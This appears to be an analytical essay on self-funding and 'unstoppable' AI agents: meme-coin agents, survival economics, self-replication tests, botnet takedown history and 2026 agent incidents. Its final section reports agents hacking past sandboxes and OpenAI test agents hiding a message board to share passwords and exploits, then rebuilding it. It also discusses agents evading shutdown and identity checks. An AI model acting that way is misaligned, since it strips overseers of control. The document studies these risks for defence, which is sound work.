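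The agent also needs to rent computing power. Usually the model runs on ordinary servers and only the wallet and tokens are on the blockchain, so the term "on-chain agents", which people often use for these programs, is misleading. A large language model is far too expensive to run on a blockchain, where thousands of nodes repeat every calculation. Some companies rent out servers for cryptocurrency without asking who the customer is. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells access to language models without requiring an account.

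Whoever deploys an agent can normally copy its private key and take its money. The agent's software can prevent this by generating the key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) cites an agent called tee_hee_he, which kept the credentials for its X account and Ethereum wallet in such hardware. No developer could act as the agent during the run, although a timer allowed recovery later.

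The seal protects the key, but the machine's owner can still switch the agent off by cutting the power. Allen and colleagues add that users have to trust that the manufacturer built the hardware as promised and kept no copy of its keys.

Finally, the agent needs income. Qu and colleagues discuss freelance work, publishing and trading, but find that most existing agents depend on one source, issuing meme coins. These are tokens people buy mainly to speculate.

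Large companies are building payment systems that keep a person in charge. *AI终于能自己花钱了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes the wallets that the internet company Cloudflare announced in August 2026. A human controls the main account and gives the agent a second wallet with a limited sum, such as $10. At the time of the announcement, customers could only reserve a name for their wallet.

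### Spore.fun's 13 descendants

Experiments with self-funding software began before language-model agents. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) reports a successful trial on an Ethereum test network in 2022. Ether on a test network has no value, so the trial could show that the code worked but not that anyone would pay for its services.

Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024, with real money. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months. They collected 17,214 posts that the first agent made on X, traced payments on the Solana blockchain and interviewed the developers.

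Each agent was a language model with a memory, running in Phala's sealed hardware. It issued a meme coin, promoted it on X and paid for its computing out of the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the software created a child with its own wallet, its own coin and a slightly altered copy of the parent's settings. An agent that did not reach this target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to self-destruct. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that holders of the parent's coin voted on the child's traits.

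The first agent's line produced two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. Only the first agent was still running when Hu and Rong wrote their paper. They give no lifespans for the other 13, but the first coin dates from 26 December and their last figures from 18 May 2025, so none of those agents can have lasted much more than five months. Hu and Rong also write that "Generation 1 was wiped out", which presumably refers to early attempts to launch child agents, since the original agent survived.

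The agents' money came from people speculating on their coins. Hu and Rong don't report any agent selling a service. A coin's valuation is a poor measure of how much an agent can spend, because it is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. On 18 May the first agent's coin was valued at $1.1 million, but the agent's wallet held $114,072.

Hu and Rong describe two main pressures on the agents, though they don't explain why each one ended. Automated traders known as snipers watched the parents' wallets and bought up each child's new coins as soon as they appeared, which left little for other buyers and drained the money the child needed. The market for meme coins also cooled, after a period that one developer remembered as "so hot" that the first two children attracted large sums almost immediately.

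Hu and Rong describe developers intervening in the agents' operation, although Phala advertises that the agents "evolve without human intervention". When snipers threatened the launches, the developers rewrote the launch procedure, first to spread the money across seven possible coins and later to have the agent abandon any launch that looked suspicious. The developers also had a kill switch for every agent. X could close an agent's account, its only way of attracting buyers, and required a verified phone number from accounts that used its programming tools.

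Spore.fun's agents therefore only partly met Qu and colleagues' definition. They ran from day to day without supervision and paid for their computing, but people made the most important adaptations. The children were copies, but they all ran on hardware from the same company, so copying gave little protection against a shutdown.

An earlier agent, Terminal of Truths, also raised its money from admirers and speculators. The researcher Andy Ayrey created it as an AI account on X, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. It then became associated with a meme coin called GOAT, which Hu and Rong say reached a valuation of $1 billion. They write that the agent issued the coin, while Marino and Juels say somebody gave it a wallet containing some of the coin.

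### Accounts from 2026

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had been running for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026. The researchers gave each agent a fixed monthly budget and treated running out of money as death. They also removed instructions in the underlying software that discouraged self-preservation, so any effort the agents made to survive was partly a result of the design.

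One agent spent most of its daily budget on waking every five minutes at night and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. The agents posted in bulk but got little response, and they found that several ways of earning money were blocked. Masumori and colleagues report a first payment from outside, but humans supplied the budgets, created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added new tools during the run.

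Each agent on the hosting platform build or die has a deposit that pays for its computing, and it can charge for small services such as checking cryptocurrency prices. The platform's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) states that agents can earn money and that many do.

The April 2026 figures on the same page are much less impressive. The eight agents that had spent the most were all 37 days old and had cost a total of $51.73. The page's list of paid services shows 119 calls at one cent each, or $1.19.

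Somebody probably gave each of the eight agents $15. Their deposits are all between $15.00 and $15.31, and for the three agents that also appear in the list of services, the amount over $15 matches their fees to within a cent. In that case, the eight earned about a dollar in all, or 2 percent of what they had cost, and some of that may have come from other agents on the platform.

build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 dead agents. Among the first 20, the platform gives a cause of death for 11, of which six ran out of money and five were shut down by their users. One of the six, called base-bridge, woke up 950 times, and its epitaph says that nobody ever used its service.

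These agents were cheap and did simple jobs, so their results are weak evidence about what the best models of December 2026 could earn. More ambitious claims tend to come without figures for income and costs. *Automaton*, a software project, advertises "the first AI that can earn its own existence", which nobody can check without such figures. Some "autonomous" agents may not be autonomous. Webull reports that a proposed class action over ElizaOS, a project whose software Spore.fun used, alleges that people secretly ran investment funds the project had advertised as AI-run.

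### How long the money lasts

Suppose an agent has a balance B, costs c a month to run and earns r a month. If r is less than c, it lasts

B / (c − r) months.

An agent can run indefinitely if its revenue is at least equal to its operating cost. *ClawCoin* (2026) expresses the same bookkeeping step by step, with each new balance equal to the old one plus revenue minus operating cost.

Bridge-tracker, an agent on build or die, had the most paid calls. Over 37 days it cost $6.96 and earned $0.32, or about $5.64 and $0.26 a month. At those rates, a fresh $15 deposit would last 2.8 months, compared with 2.7 months without any customers, so the customers would add about four days. To break even, it would need 564 calls a month instead of 26.

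More capable agents cost more to run. *build or die* estimates that a lightly used agent running on a small model costs $3 to $15 a month, while a busy one running on a top model costs $200 to $2,000. Qu and colleagues cite a model maker's figure of about $1 an hour, or about $730 a month for an agent that runs continuously.

| Case | Balance | Cost per month | Income per month | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
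| bridge-tracker with a fresh deposit | $15 | $5.64 | $0.26 | 2.8 months |
| Nonstop agent at $1 an hour | $1,000 | $730 | $0 | 1.4 months |
| The same agent with the Spore.fun balance | $114,072 | $730 | $0 | 13 years |
| Busy agent on a top model with the Spore.fun balance | $114,072 | $2,000 | $0 | 4.8 years |

The last two rows are hypothetical, because Hu and Rong don't report what the first Spore.fun agent cost to run, and the value of its holdings could have collapsed. But the rows show that one successful coin could keep an agent going for years without further income, so a long-running agent may just have had a lucky start.

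The best earnings figure that Qu and colleagues cite is from a LinkedIn post by a user whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, the agent would have cost $168 to run that week and made a small profit. The figure covers a single week and comes from the agent's own builder, and the money came through a platform that could have stopped paying at any time.

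The formula also assumes steady income and costs. An agent that makes a profit on average can still run out of money after a few bad months. If it has B dollars in reserve and its monthly surplus averages m with standard deviation s, the chance that it eventually goes broke is roughly e^(−2mB/s²). For an average surplus of $50 and a standard deviation of $500, that chance is 67 percent with $1,000 in reserve and 14 percent with $5,000.

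A single mistake can also wipe out the reserve. Marino and Juels describe an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker $100,000 in ether after the attacker gave it a false command.

When computing gets cheaper, an agent can run longer on the same balance, but its competitors benefit too. If thousands of agents can offer the same price-checking service for a few dollars a month, none of them is likely to earn much from it.

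### Tests of independent survival

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute created RepliBench, a set of tests to measure whether AI models could copy themselves and keep running without help. The tests covered obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there.

No model could do everything. The best one usually succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about three quarters of the task groups. Models were good at renting computing but often failed to set up working copies on it or keep their access, and identity checks also hindered them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that several of these abilities had improved by later in 2025, but AISI cautioned that this was only in controlled, simplified environments.

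In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that a freely downloadable model had copied itself across four test machines with no human help. That August, Allen and colleagues wrote that copying onto outside machines "remains out of reach", but they relied on the 2025 RepliBench results.

The May experiment tested copying but did not test whether agents could earn money. An agent that takes over other people's machines has almost no running costs, so it could last without any income, as botnets do. For agents that pay their own costs, Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive test that measures both revenue and costs. They cite a 2025 study in which the best agents completed only a few percent of realistic freelance projects, but models have since improved so much that the figure is mainly of historical interest.

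### "Unstoppable" agents

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI agents that nobody can shut down. They imagine someone deliberately releasing an agent to keep itself running, or an agent built for ordinary work escaping its restrictions and copying itself elsewhere. Money and continued operation might also be useful for almost any goal, so an agent could pursue both without being told to.

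This is speculation about the future. Allen and colleagues name no existing agent that fits their definition, and their list of research problems includes working out which of these threats are realistic. Their evidence is that models can work on their own for longer and are getting better at copying themselves and finding security flaws. None of that shows an agent could pay for its own computing, although an agent running on stolen computing might not need to.

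The legal argument is stronger. In the Tornado Cash case, prosecutors treated the developers as the operators of a business. If an agent sets up and runs a service by itself, it is unclear who the operator is or whom a court could order to stop it.

Qu and colleagues expect many developers to keep a financial stake in their agents, for example by sharing a wallet with them or taking a cut of their profits. This would make the developers easier to identify, and a developer who shares a wallet could withdraw the money the agent needs to keep running.

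### Agents whose owners die

In their speculative paper, Hu and Fangting call agents without living owners "feral", by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild. They argue that a dead owner's agent would keep trading, but that nobody would notice or correct changes in its behaviour. Over time, it would keep whatever habits brought in money, including harmful ones.

Hu and Fangting invent an Ethereum standard that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir, then look for ways to defeat it. Criminals could have a living owner declared dead and take over the agents. They could also hide a real death, or even kill someone for the inheritance. Stricter checks would make a verified human identity more valuable and so more worth faking. In the last step, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks for it, invents a human heir and inherits itself. Hu and Fangting conclude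 that no rule of this kind would solve the problem, because each new check would lead to a new way around it.

The scenario depends on the agent earning enough to cover its running costs. Hu and Fangting say their starting point is not hypothetical, citing Spore.fun. But all of Spore.fun's later agents were gone within months, while the people behind them were alive and helping. If an owner who covers an agent's losses dies, the agent has B / (c − r) months left, where B is its balance, c its monthly costs and r its monthly revenue. For bridge-tracker with a full deposit, that is less than three months.

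Adding money to a bankrupt agent's wallet revives the agent only if somebody has kept the rest of it. The platform build or die gives an owner 24 hours to add money before it releases the agent's virtual machine. The wallet still exists after that, but paying into it would not restart the agent.

An owner could instead leave the agent an endowment. Hu and Long propose agents that carry out a dead person's will and spend no more than the yield on the money left to them. At a yield of 4 percent a year, an agent as cheap to run as bridge-tracker would need about $1,700, and one that cost $1 an hour would need $219,000. Relatives could add to the endowment. One participant in their study, who had a background of Chinese ancestor veneration, imagined grandchildren sending cryptocurrency as an offering that the ancestor could "actually spend".

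Even a well-funded agent would depend on companies continuing to sell it computing power, and it would need to switch models when its own was withdrawn. Hu and Long's project is a speculative design with a working website where visitors can draft a will and try a simulated agent. Hu and Long have not activated any of the wills.

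## Which ways of shutting software down have worked

An AI agent that rents its computers stops when its money runs out. Most of the worms, botnets and contracts described so far ran on machines that other people paid for, so people had to find other ways to stop them. The table shows how long each had gone, as of December 2026, without an owner or with one who had almost no control over it, and the results of attempts to stop it.

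| Case | Time with no owner, or almost none | What kept it running | Who paid | What people tried | What worked | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 17 years | Old Windows machines and its own spreading | Owners of infected machines | Patches, sinkholes, clean-up centres | Sinkholes kept orders out | Infections in industrial networks |
| PlugX worm | At least 3 years | USB drives | Owners of infected machines | Sinkhole, self-delete command | Self-delete command, on computers that called in | Infected drives and offline computers |
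| Mozi | 5 years, though somebody used the key in 2023 | Constant new infections | Owners of infected devices | Arrests, kill switch | Kill switch, in part | About 12,500 devices a day in 2025 |
| Sality | 3 months, after 23 years with an operator | Infected program files | Owners of infected machines | False peer lists, seized domains | Both together | Malware on some 15,000 machines |
| Kelihos | None known | An operator who bought new infections | Victims and operator | Four takeovers, one arrest | Fourth takeover plus the arrest | No successor |
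| Glupteba | None known | Operators, with a backup on Bitcoin | Victims and operators | Seized servers, lawsuit | Nothing lasting | Active again within six months |
| Glassworm | None known | Operators, with four command channels | Victims and operators | Action against all four channels | Cut off the existing bots | Similar malware within two weeks |
| Tornado Cash pools | 6 years | Ethereum's nodes | Users, through fees | Sanctions, arrests | Nothing stopped them, but use fell by about 70% | About $444 million in ether |
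| The DAO | Weeks | Ethereum's nodes | Callers, through fees | Counter-theft, hard fork | Hard fork | The theft, on Ethereum Classic |
| Parity wallets | 9 years | Ethereum's nodes | The network | Proposals to restore the code | Nothing | 513,774 frozen ether |
| Forsage | Nearly 7 years | Ethereum's nodes and human promoters | Participants | Regulators' orders, criminal charges | Promoters moved on | A contract anyone can still call |
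| Lost bitcoin wallets | Up to 17 years | Bitcoin's network | The network | Guessing passwords and weak keys | Recovered a few | Perhaps 2.8 to 3.8 million bitcoin |
| Spore.fun's later agents | None | Token sales | Speculators | Self-destruct rule, kill switch | Unclear | None of the 13 |

Conficker, PlugX and Mozi are the only programs in the table that have kept spreading for years with no working owner, and nobody has completely shut any of them down.

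### Servers and hosting companies

Police and security companies often target the servers first. In late 2008 McColo, a company that hosted many botnet servers, lost its internet connection. Robertson (2010) reports in *Huge 'botnet' amputated, but criminals reconnect* that worldwide spam fell by half almost instantly but began climbing again within days.

In March 2010 another host, AS Troyak, went offline. It connected 68 servers that controlled machines infected with Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords. The network company Cisco estimated that up to a quarter of all Zeus machines lost contact overnight, but the servers reconnected through a new provider in less than a day. Traffic to them had jumped the weekend before, so the criminals may have expected the shutdown and already been pointing their bots elsewhere.

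In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that three days later one of them was running under a new domain and already ranked among the million most visited sites. Its owner had registered the spare domain in June, and customers' old passwords still worked. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), which reviews almost a decade of police action against booters, found that activity fell considerably after several operations, but often not for long, because customers moved to other booters.

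### Emotet, TrickBot and Operation Endgame

Emotet, a botnet that spread by email and sold other criminals access to its victims, was back by November 2021 despite a thorough police operation earlier that year. In January, police in several countries took over its servers, in what Fortune (2024) calls a massive takedown. They used the servers to send the bots an update that uninstalled the malware in April.

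The operators of another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing a new version of Emotet on machines they already controlled. Microsoft and the US military's Cyber Command had each tried to disrupt TrickBot in autumn 2020, without lasting success. Deleting the old copies of Emotet could not prevent its return, because criminals still had the code and another way to distribute it.

In May 2024, European and North American police began Operation Endgame, a series of actions against malware that criminals use to break into networks, often before a ransomware attack. The first round led to four arrests. In the second, a year later, authorities obtained arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). Security Affairs' *A new round of Europol’s Operation Endgame dismantled Rhadamanthys, Venom RAT* reports that 650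 domains were also taken down in that round. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* reports that the third round included the arrest in Greece of the suspected main operator of VenomRAT, a program for controlling computers remotely.

In June 2026, investigators flagged €41 million of criminals' cryptocurrency to make it harder to use (Shadowserver, *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*, 2026). In November, they cleaned 681 hacked websites that were spreading a program called Gootloader (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026).

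| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | SystemBC, SmokeLoader, IcedID, Pikabot, Bumblebee | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | Fortune |
| May 2025 | DanaBot and others | 300 | 650 | Security Affairs |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,025 | 20 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | Shadowserver |
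| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | Otto |

At least two of the first round's five targets returned within the year. Apostol (2026), in *SystemBC Infections Exceed 10,000, Including Systems Linked to Government Hosting*, reports that criminals were distributing SystemBC again by August 2024 and SmokeLoader by December. SystemBC routes other criminals' traffic through infected machines. In February 2026 researchers found it at more than 10,000 internet addresses, along with a new version for Linux that no major antivirus product detected. DanaBot, which steals banking passwords, came back in November 2025, six months after police acted against it.

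The police have adapted by continuing to remove servers after a takedown. Politie's *Operation Endgame*, a Dutch police announcement from June 2026, describes StealC and Amadey as taken down "again". StealC steals saved passwords and sends them to whoever rented the program. Its customers evidently kept setting up new servers after June, but the Dutch police kept watching for them. By 12 November, the police and their partners had removed 102, about five a week, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

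The shutdown of Rhadamanthys, another password stealer, may prove more lasting. Rhadamanthys infected more than 525,000 machines between March and November 2025, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026). Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026), which counts the servers that control malware, no longer lists it among the top 20 families for the first half of 2026. The twentieth family had 65 servers. Some Rhadamanthys customers may have switched to another program.

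The market as a whole doesn't seem to have shrunk. Spamhaus found 14,952 control servers in the first half of 2026, 30 percent fewer than in the previous six months but slightly more than the 14,248 it found in the first half of 2024, when Endgame began. It counted about 81,600 over those two and a half years, while Endgame's first four rounds took down roughly 1,750, or 2 percent as many. That percentage understates the effect because the police chose important targets, but it shows how easily criminals replace servers.

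### Takedowns that missed domains

Some takedowns fail because the defenders don't know all of a botnet's domains. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for measuring how much three well-known takedowns had missed.

They started with the domains each operation had targeted. They found other domains that had pointed to the same servers in the week before, using a large North American internet provider's records of its customers' domain lookups. They then checked which of these domains known malware used. They also ran the malware in a laboratory while making its servers appear offline, to see what it did next.

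Researchers scored each takedown by dividing the median daily lookups of the malware-linked domains by those of the domains the defenders had captured. A ratio of 1 or less suggests that the defenders captured the domains that mattered. The September 2011 action against Kelihos scored 0.91, and a March 2012 action against a large Zeus botnet scored 0.98. Six months later, Microsoft took control of 3322.org, a domain whose subdomains served the Nitol botnet and other malware. That action scored 13.8, so most of the malware's traffic went to domains that Microsoft had not captured.

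The system also flagged domains with a bad reputation but no known link to malware. Counting these domains makes all three takedowns look incomplete, but some may have been innocent sites that shared a server with a botnet. A defender who seizes every suspicious domain will sometimes cut off legitimate users.

A botnet can recover even after a takedown that scores well. Lookups of Kelihos' captured domains stopped on the day of the takedown, but new versions soon appeared. Nadji and colleagues suggest that the malware's peer-to-peer backup channel may have helped it recover. A simpler explanation is that the operator rebuilt the botnet after each takeover, as CrowdStrike reports.

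The Zeus operation also disrupted another group's work. Microsoft captured more domains than the court order listed, and traffic fell at the same time to a sinkhole that other defenders were already running. Nadji and colleagues think the two groups were competing for the same domains, because defenders had no central way to tell one another what they were sinkholing.

### Sinkholes need owners too

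A sinkhole works only while somebody renews its domains and maintains its settings. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced what happened to 625,692 seized domains over six years, using lists of malicious domains and historical records of where each name had pointed and who had registered it.

Defenders captured almost two thirds of the sinkholed domains before anyone used them. Most of these came from lists of names that malware such as Conficker generates. Defenders held domains for about two years on average, and Microsoft held its domains for about three, but Conficker has been running for far longer.

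By 2018, anyone could buy 56 percent of the seized domains and 14 percent of those seized within the previous ten months. Many infected machines would still have been trying to reach the recently seized ones. Alowaisheq and colleagues could confirm only two cases in which criminals had reused a domain. One was a site selling illicit medicines, which defenders seized in 2008, 2010 and 2017. The search would have missed most cases because it covered only domains that defenders had later seized again and that a web archive had saved in between.

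Defenders also lost control of domains they were still using. The Conficker Working Group let the names of three of its own sinkhole servers expire in February 2011, and strangers bought them. When the first changed hands that May, 88,392 of the worm's domains still depended on it. The three expired names still had 29,677 domains pointing to them in July 2018. The buyers could not have given Conficker orders without its makers' private key, but they could have collected the addresses of infected machines that contacted those domains. There may not have been many such machines, because the worm tries a different list of domains each day.

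The FBI made a similar mistake with carders.org, a domain it seized in 2012. It stopped using the cloud service that directed the domain's traffic but left the domain pointing to it. Alowaisheq and colleagues opened an account with the same service and, after several attempts, were able to send the domain's visitors to their own server.

### What protects a peer-to-peer botnet

Rossow and colleagues studied eight families of peer-to-peer botnets that appeared between 2006 and 2011, and tested attacks on the ones still running. Attacks on the peer lists of several botnets worked at first, but those botnets recovered because their bots could switch to a backup channel.

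The botnets differed greatly in how well they resisted sinkholing. Kelihos was an easy target, while Rossow and colleagues called Sality's design "extremely resilient".

A botnet's resistance to sinkholing did not reliably predict how long it lasted. ZeroAccess, which installed other criminals' programs for payment, was one of the longest-lived botnets in the study and also one of the easier ones to sinkhole. Its survival suggests that nobody had seriously tried to stop it. How long a botnet lasts may therefore depend more on defenders' priorities than on the software.

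Digital signatures gave better protection against commands from outsiders. Storm, Waledac and Miner did not sign their commands, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could make Storm's bots run a program. All four families still active in November 2012 used signatures. In some, a defender could record an old command and resend it, but could not write a new one. An early version of ZeroAccess used a 512-bit key. Mathematicians had first broken a key of that length in 1999, so an outsider could calculate the private key.

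### Cleaning machines and arresting operators

Most clean-ups depend on the owners of infected machines. After the 2014 action against GameOver Zeus, British authorities urged people to check their computers, and the publicity helped. The National Crime Agency (2014) reported a massive uptake of antivirus tools and a two-thirds drop in the number of British internet addresses contacting the sinkhole. In July, US authorities reported a 31 percent fall in infections, less than half the British drop, although the two figures may cover different periods.

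Police can sometimes remove malware from victims' computers themselves. In August 2023 the FBI used a court order to delete Qakbot, a program that gave other criminals access to the computers it infected. According to Shadowserver, the authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency and the operators' database of more than 700,000 infections. With that database, Shadowserver could then warn victims who might have other malware.

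Arrests matter most when a botnet's operators are likely to fight back. In December 2009, defenders took over the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines. Its operators then bribed a domain company to regain control, according to Nadji and colleagues. Spanish police arrested three men the following March, as eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* reports. Arrests did much less against malware that could spread without its makers, such as Mozi.

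### How the methods rank

The methods appear below roughly in order of how lasting their results were.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | How often the target returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the ledger | The target's money, or possibly its code | The old chain, if anyone keeps it running | Not on the main chain, but Ethereum has done it only once for a theft |
| Using the software's own command | The malware, on every machine that receives the command | Offline machines, USB drives and free operators | PlugX and Mozi survived in part; criminals rebuilt Emotet in seven months |
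| Poisoning peer lists | The operator's control of existing bots | The malware and the operator | Kelihos three times out of four; criminals began building a new botnet from a GameOver Zeus variant about six weeks after the takedown; Sality has no known revival |
| Sinkholing domains | Orders sent through those domains | The malware, and any other channel | Conficker's makers got through in early 2009, then gave up |
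| Cleaning machines one by one | The malware and perhaps the flaw that let it in | Every machine whose owner does nothing | Often, where infected neighbours or drives remained |
| Arresting people | The operator | The malware, the code and any partners | No known return of Kelihos or Mariposa; Mozi kept spreading |
| Sanctioning users | Law-abiding users and the businesses that serve them | The contract and determined users | Tornado Cash never stopped |
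| Seizing servers and domains alone | The current command channel | Everything else | Nearly always, within a day to seven months |

The ranking would differ from target to target. Arrest ranks low by itself, but the takeovers of Kelihos and Mariposa probably would not have lasted without it. Changing the ledger is the most complete method, but it works only on a blockchain. It also needs the consent of thousands of people, who refused it to the owners of the Parity wallets.

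Even fewer methods work on software with no owner, because it has no operator to arrest and often no server to seize. Defenders can delete it with its own command if they have the key or it doesn't check for one. Otherwise, people have to clean or replace the machines. In the meantime, a sinkhole can keep strangers from taking the software over.

### Botnets that nobody remembers

The cases in the first table are a poor sample of malware in general. People study Conficker in 2026 because it is still around, and few write about a worm that disappeared after six months.

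Suppose criminals abandon 1,000 pieces of malware and half of the survivors die out each year. Their average lifetime is about 17 months, and only one is likely to last ten years. A researcher who looks for old malware after a decade will find that one, and might wrongly conclude that abandoned malware lasts at least ten years.

In March 2012 the security company Kaspersky Lab and its partners sinkholed one version of Kelihos, a more ordinary botnet than Conficker. *Kelihos Botnet Thrives, Despite Takedowns* (Schwartz, 2013) reports that this version shrank from about 116,000 machines to about 1,000 in the year to November 2013. It was therefore halving about every two months, compared with every 77 weeks for Conficker in a typical country. This is probably because Conficker kept infecting machines by itself, while nobody was still installing the old version of Kelihos.

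Dave Dittrich, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Schwartz that this was about what he had expected. He had watched another abandoned botnet, Nugache, die out over about a year and a half, starting in 2008.

The well-known botnets are also unusual in their design. Conficker, Mozi, Sality, Kelihos and GameOver Zeus all used peer-to-peer networks, algorithmically generated domain names or both. Of 45 botnets active when Nadji and colleagues did their study, 42 used domain names so simply that defenders could probably have stopped them through those names alone. Most of the malicious domains that the anti-spam group Spamhaus sinkholed were also short-lived, and Alowaisheq and colleagues found that three quarters had been active for less than 100 days.

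Reports of comebacks are skewed in the same way, because a botnet's return makes news and its continued absence usually doesn't. "Nearly always" in the table may therefore be too pessimistic. No study seems to follow all the malware released in a given year until each program dies out. The Spamhaus figures come closest to a full count, but they measure how many control servers its researchers found, not how long any botnet lasted.

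### Cases with no end date

Even a fair sample would include botnets still running when the study ended. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the researcher knows only that each botnet lasted at least as long as it was observed.

Rossow and colleagues studied eight families, four of which were censored in this way. Three of those four can now be filled in.

| Botnet | Age in November 2012 | Age when its operator lost control |
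|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| Kelihos, all versions | 2 years | 6.4 years |
| Sality's peer-to-peer version | 4.8 years | 18.6 years |
| Average | 2.7 years | 9.2 years |

Treating the 2012 ages of botnets that were still running as complete lifetimes would have understated those lifetimes by a factor of more than three. Leaving these botnets out would have been no better, because they tend to be the longest-lived.

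A botnet that goes quiet may also be censored, meaning that the date of its last known activity is only the earliest date it could have ended. eWeek reported that Harnig, which installed other criminals' malware, had been inactive for some time, but its owners still had the servers and could have restarted it.

The usual way to estimate how often software ends, when some of it is still running, is to divide the number of endings by the total time observed. Conficker, Mozi and PlugX have together spent about 25 years without a working owner and none has ended, so the estimated rate is zero, which can't be right as a forecast. If such software ended at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of seeing no endings in 25 years would be e^(−25λ), which drops below 5 percent once λ is more than about 0.12. So if the three were a random sample, we could rule out a rate much higher than 12 percent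 a year.

These cases are not a random sample, and adding forgotten ones can greatly change the average lifetime. With Nugache and the sinkholed version of Kelihos included, at about a year and a half each, there are two endings in 28 years of combined running time, or an average lifetime of 14 years. Twenty more botnets like those two would bring the average down to 2.6 years. Nobody knows how many forgotten cases there are.

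Whether a shutdown worked also depends on what counts as an ending. Kelihos still had about 1,000 infected machines when Dittrich described it as dying out, so by the standard people apply to Conficker it was still running.

In recorded cases, malware that lost its owner kept running for anywhere from about a year and a half to at least 17 years, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate a rate. Most cases probably fall near the lower end, especially if the malware can't spread by itself.

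## What the record implies for rogue AI agents

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts and keeps itself running outside the control of any person or organisation. People who expect such agents to be hard to stop often point to old malware. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Simple ownerless software has kept running for years.
2. AI agents would be more capable than that software.
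3. So AI agents would be at least as hard to stop.

The first premise is true of Conficker, Mozi and the PlugX worm, but they are exceptions. Nugache and an abandoned version of Kelihos, both more ordinary botnets, had almost died out after about a year and a half.

The second premise is already true in one respect. Conficker could exploit one Windows flaw, guess weak passwords and copy itself to USB drives. The model tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* hacked its way across four test machines without help.

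Conficker had very few abilities. It lasted because it ran on any unpatched Windows PC, the PC's owner paid for the electricity, and few people thought it worth removing. A much more capable program might have none of these advantages, so the long survival of old software doesn't show that a rogue AI agent would also last.

### What capability would add

Some botnets lasted longer because the people running them were skilled. Peter Levashov rebuilt Kelihos after three takeovers. Glupteba's operators started posting new domains on the day Google announced its lawsuit. An AI agent that can plan would be like a botnet with its operator built in, so Kelihos and Glupteba are better guides to it than Conficker is.

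Sality's operator could not repair the flaw that researchers had tested in 2013, and CrowdStrike used it 13 years later. An agent that can edit its own code might fix such a flaw soon after somebody first exploited it. But a bad edit can break the agent, and copies that edit themselves separately may become unable to communicate with each other, like the bots on Sality's two networks. Defenders would then face a divided population, but no single method would work against every copy.

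An agent could also react while a takedown is under way. Defenders had to guard against the same response from the human operator of GameOver Zeus. An agent that runs continuously could respond within minutes, while a person may be asleep or slow to understand what has happened.

Some people might help a rogue agent. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, expects that some would do it for money, some because the agent had persuaded them, and some out of misguided ideology. Police could arrest the helpers but not the agent. Rohlf (2024) writes in the essay *AI Replication* that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." With no operator to arrest, police would lose a method that seems to have mattered against the Kelihos botnet.

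### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies admitted that their agents had hacked systems they were not supposed to access. Greenbaum's *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. By 9 September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) had counted three major escapes from sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies test agents.

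None of these incidents seems to have involved a system that kept running after people tried to stop it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes the case with the most precise timing, in which an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. That figure measures how quickly OpenAI reacted and is not evidence that the agent resisted. The agent was also presumably running on computers that OpenAI controlled, which makes this close to the easiest case for a defender.

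The closest case to a recovery involved a group of OpenAI's test agents. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the agents found a way to leave messages for later agents inside the company's systems, and used it as a message board to share passwords, strategies and ways of exploiting software. OpenAI's researchers wiped the board while dealing with a server outage, without knowing it was there. Within two days the agents had found another way to communicate, and they then coordinated more aggressively. They eventually got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

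The wipe was an accident, not an attempt to shut the agents down. The episode shows that agents can restore a lost communication channel without any human telling them to, which Conficker and Mozi could not do. But the agents had lost only their messages. OpenAI was still supplying the computers and starting new agents, so the group never had to keep itself running.

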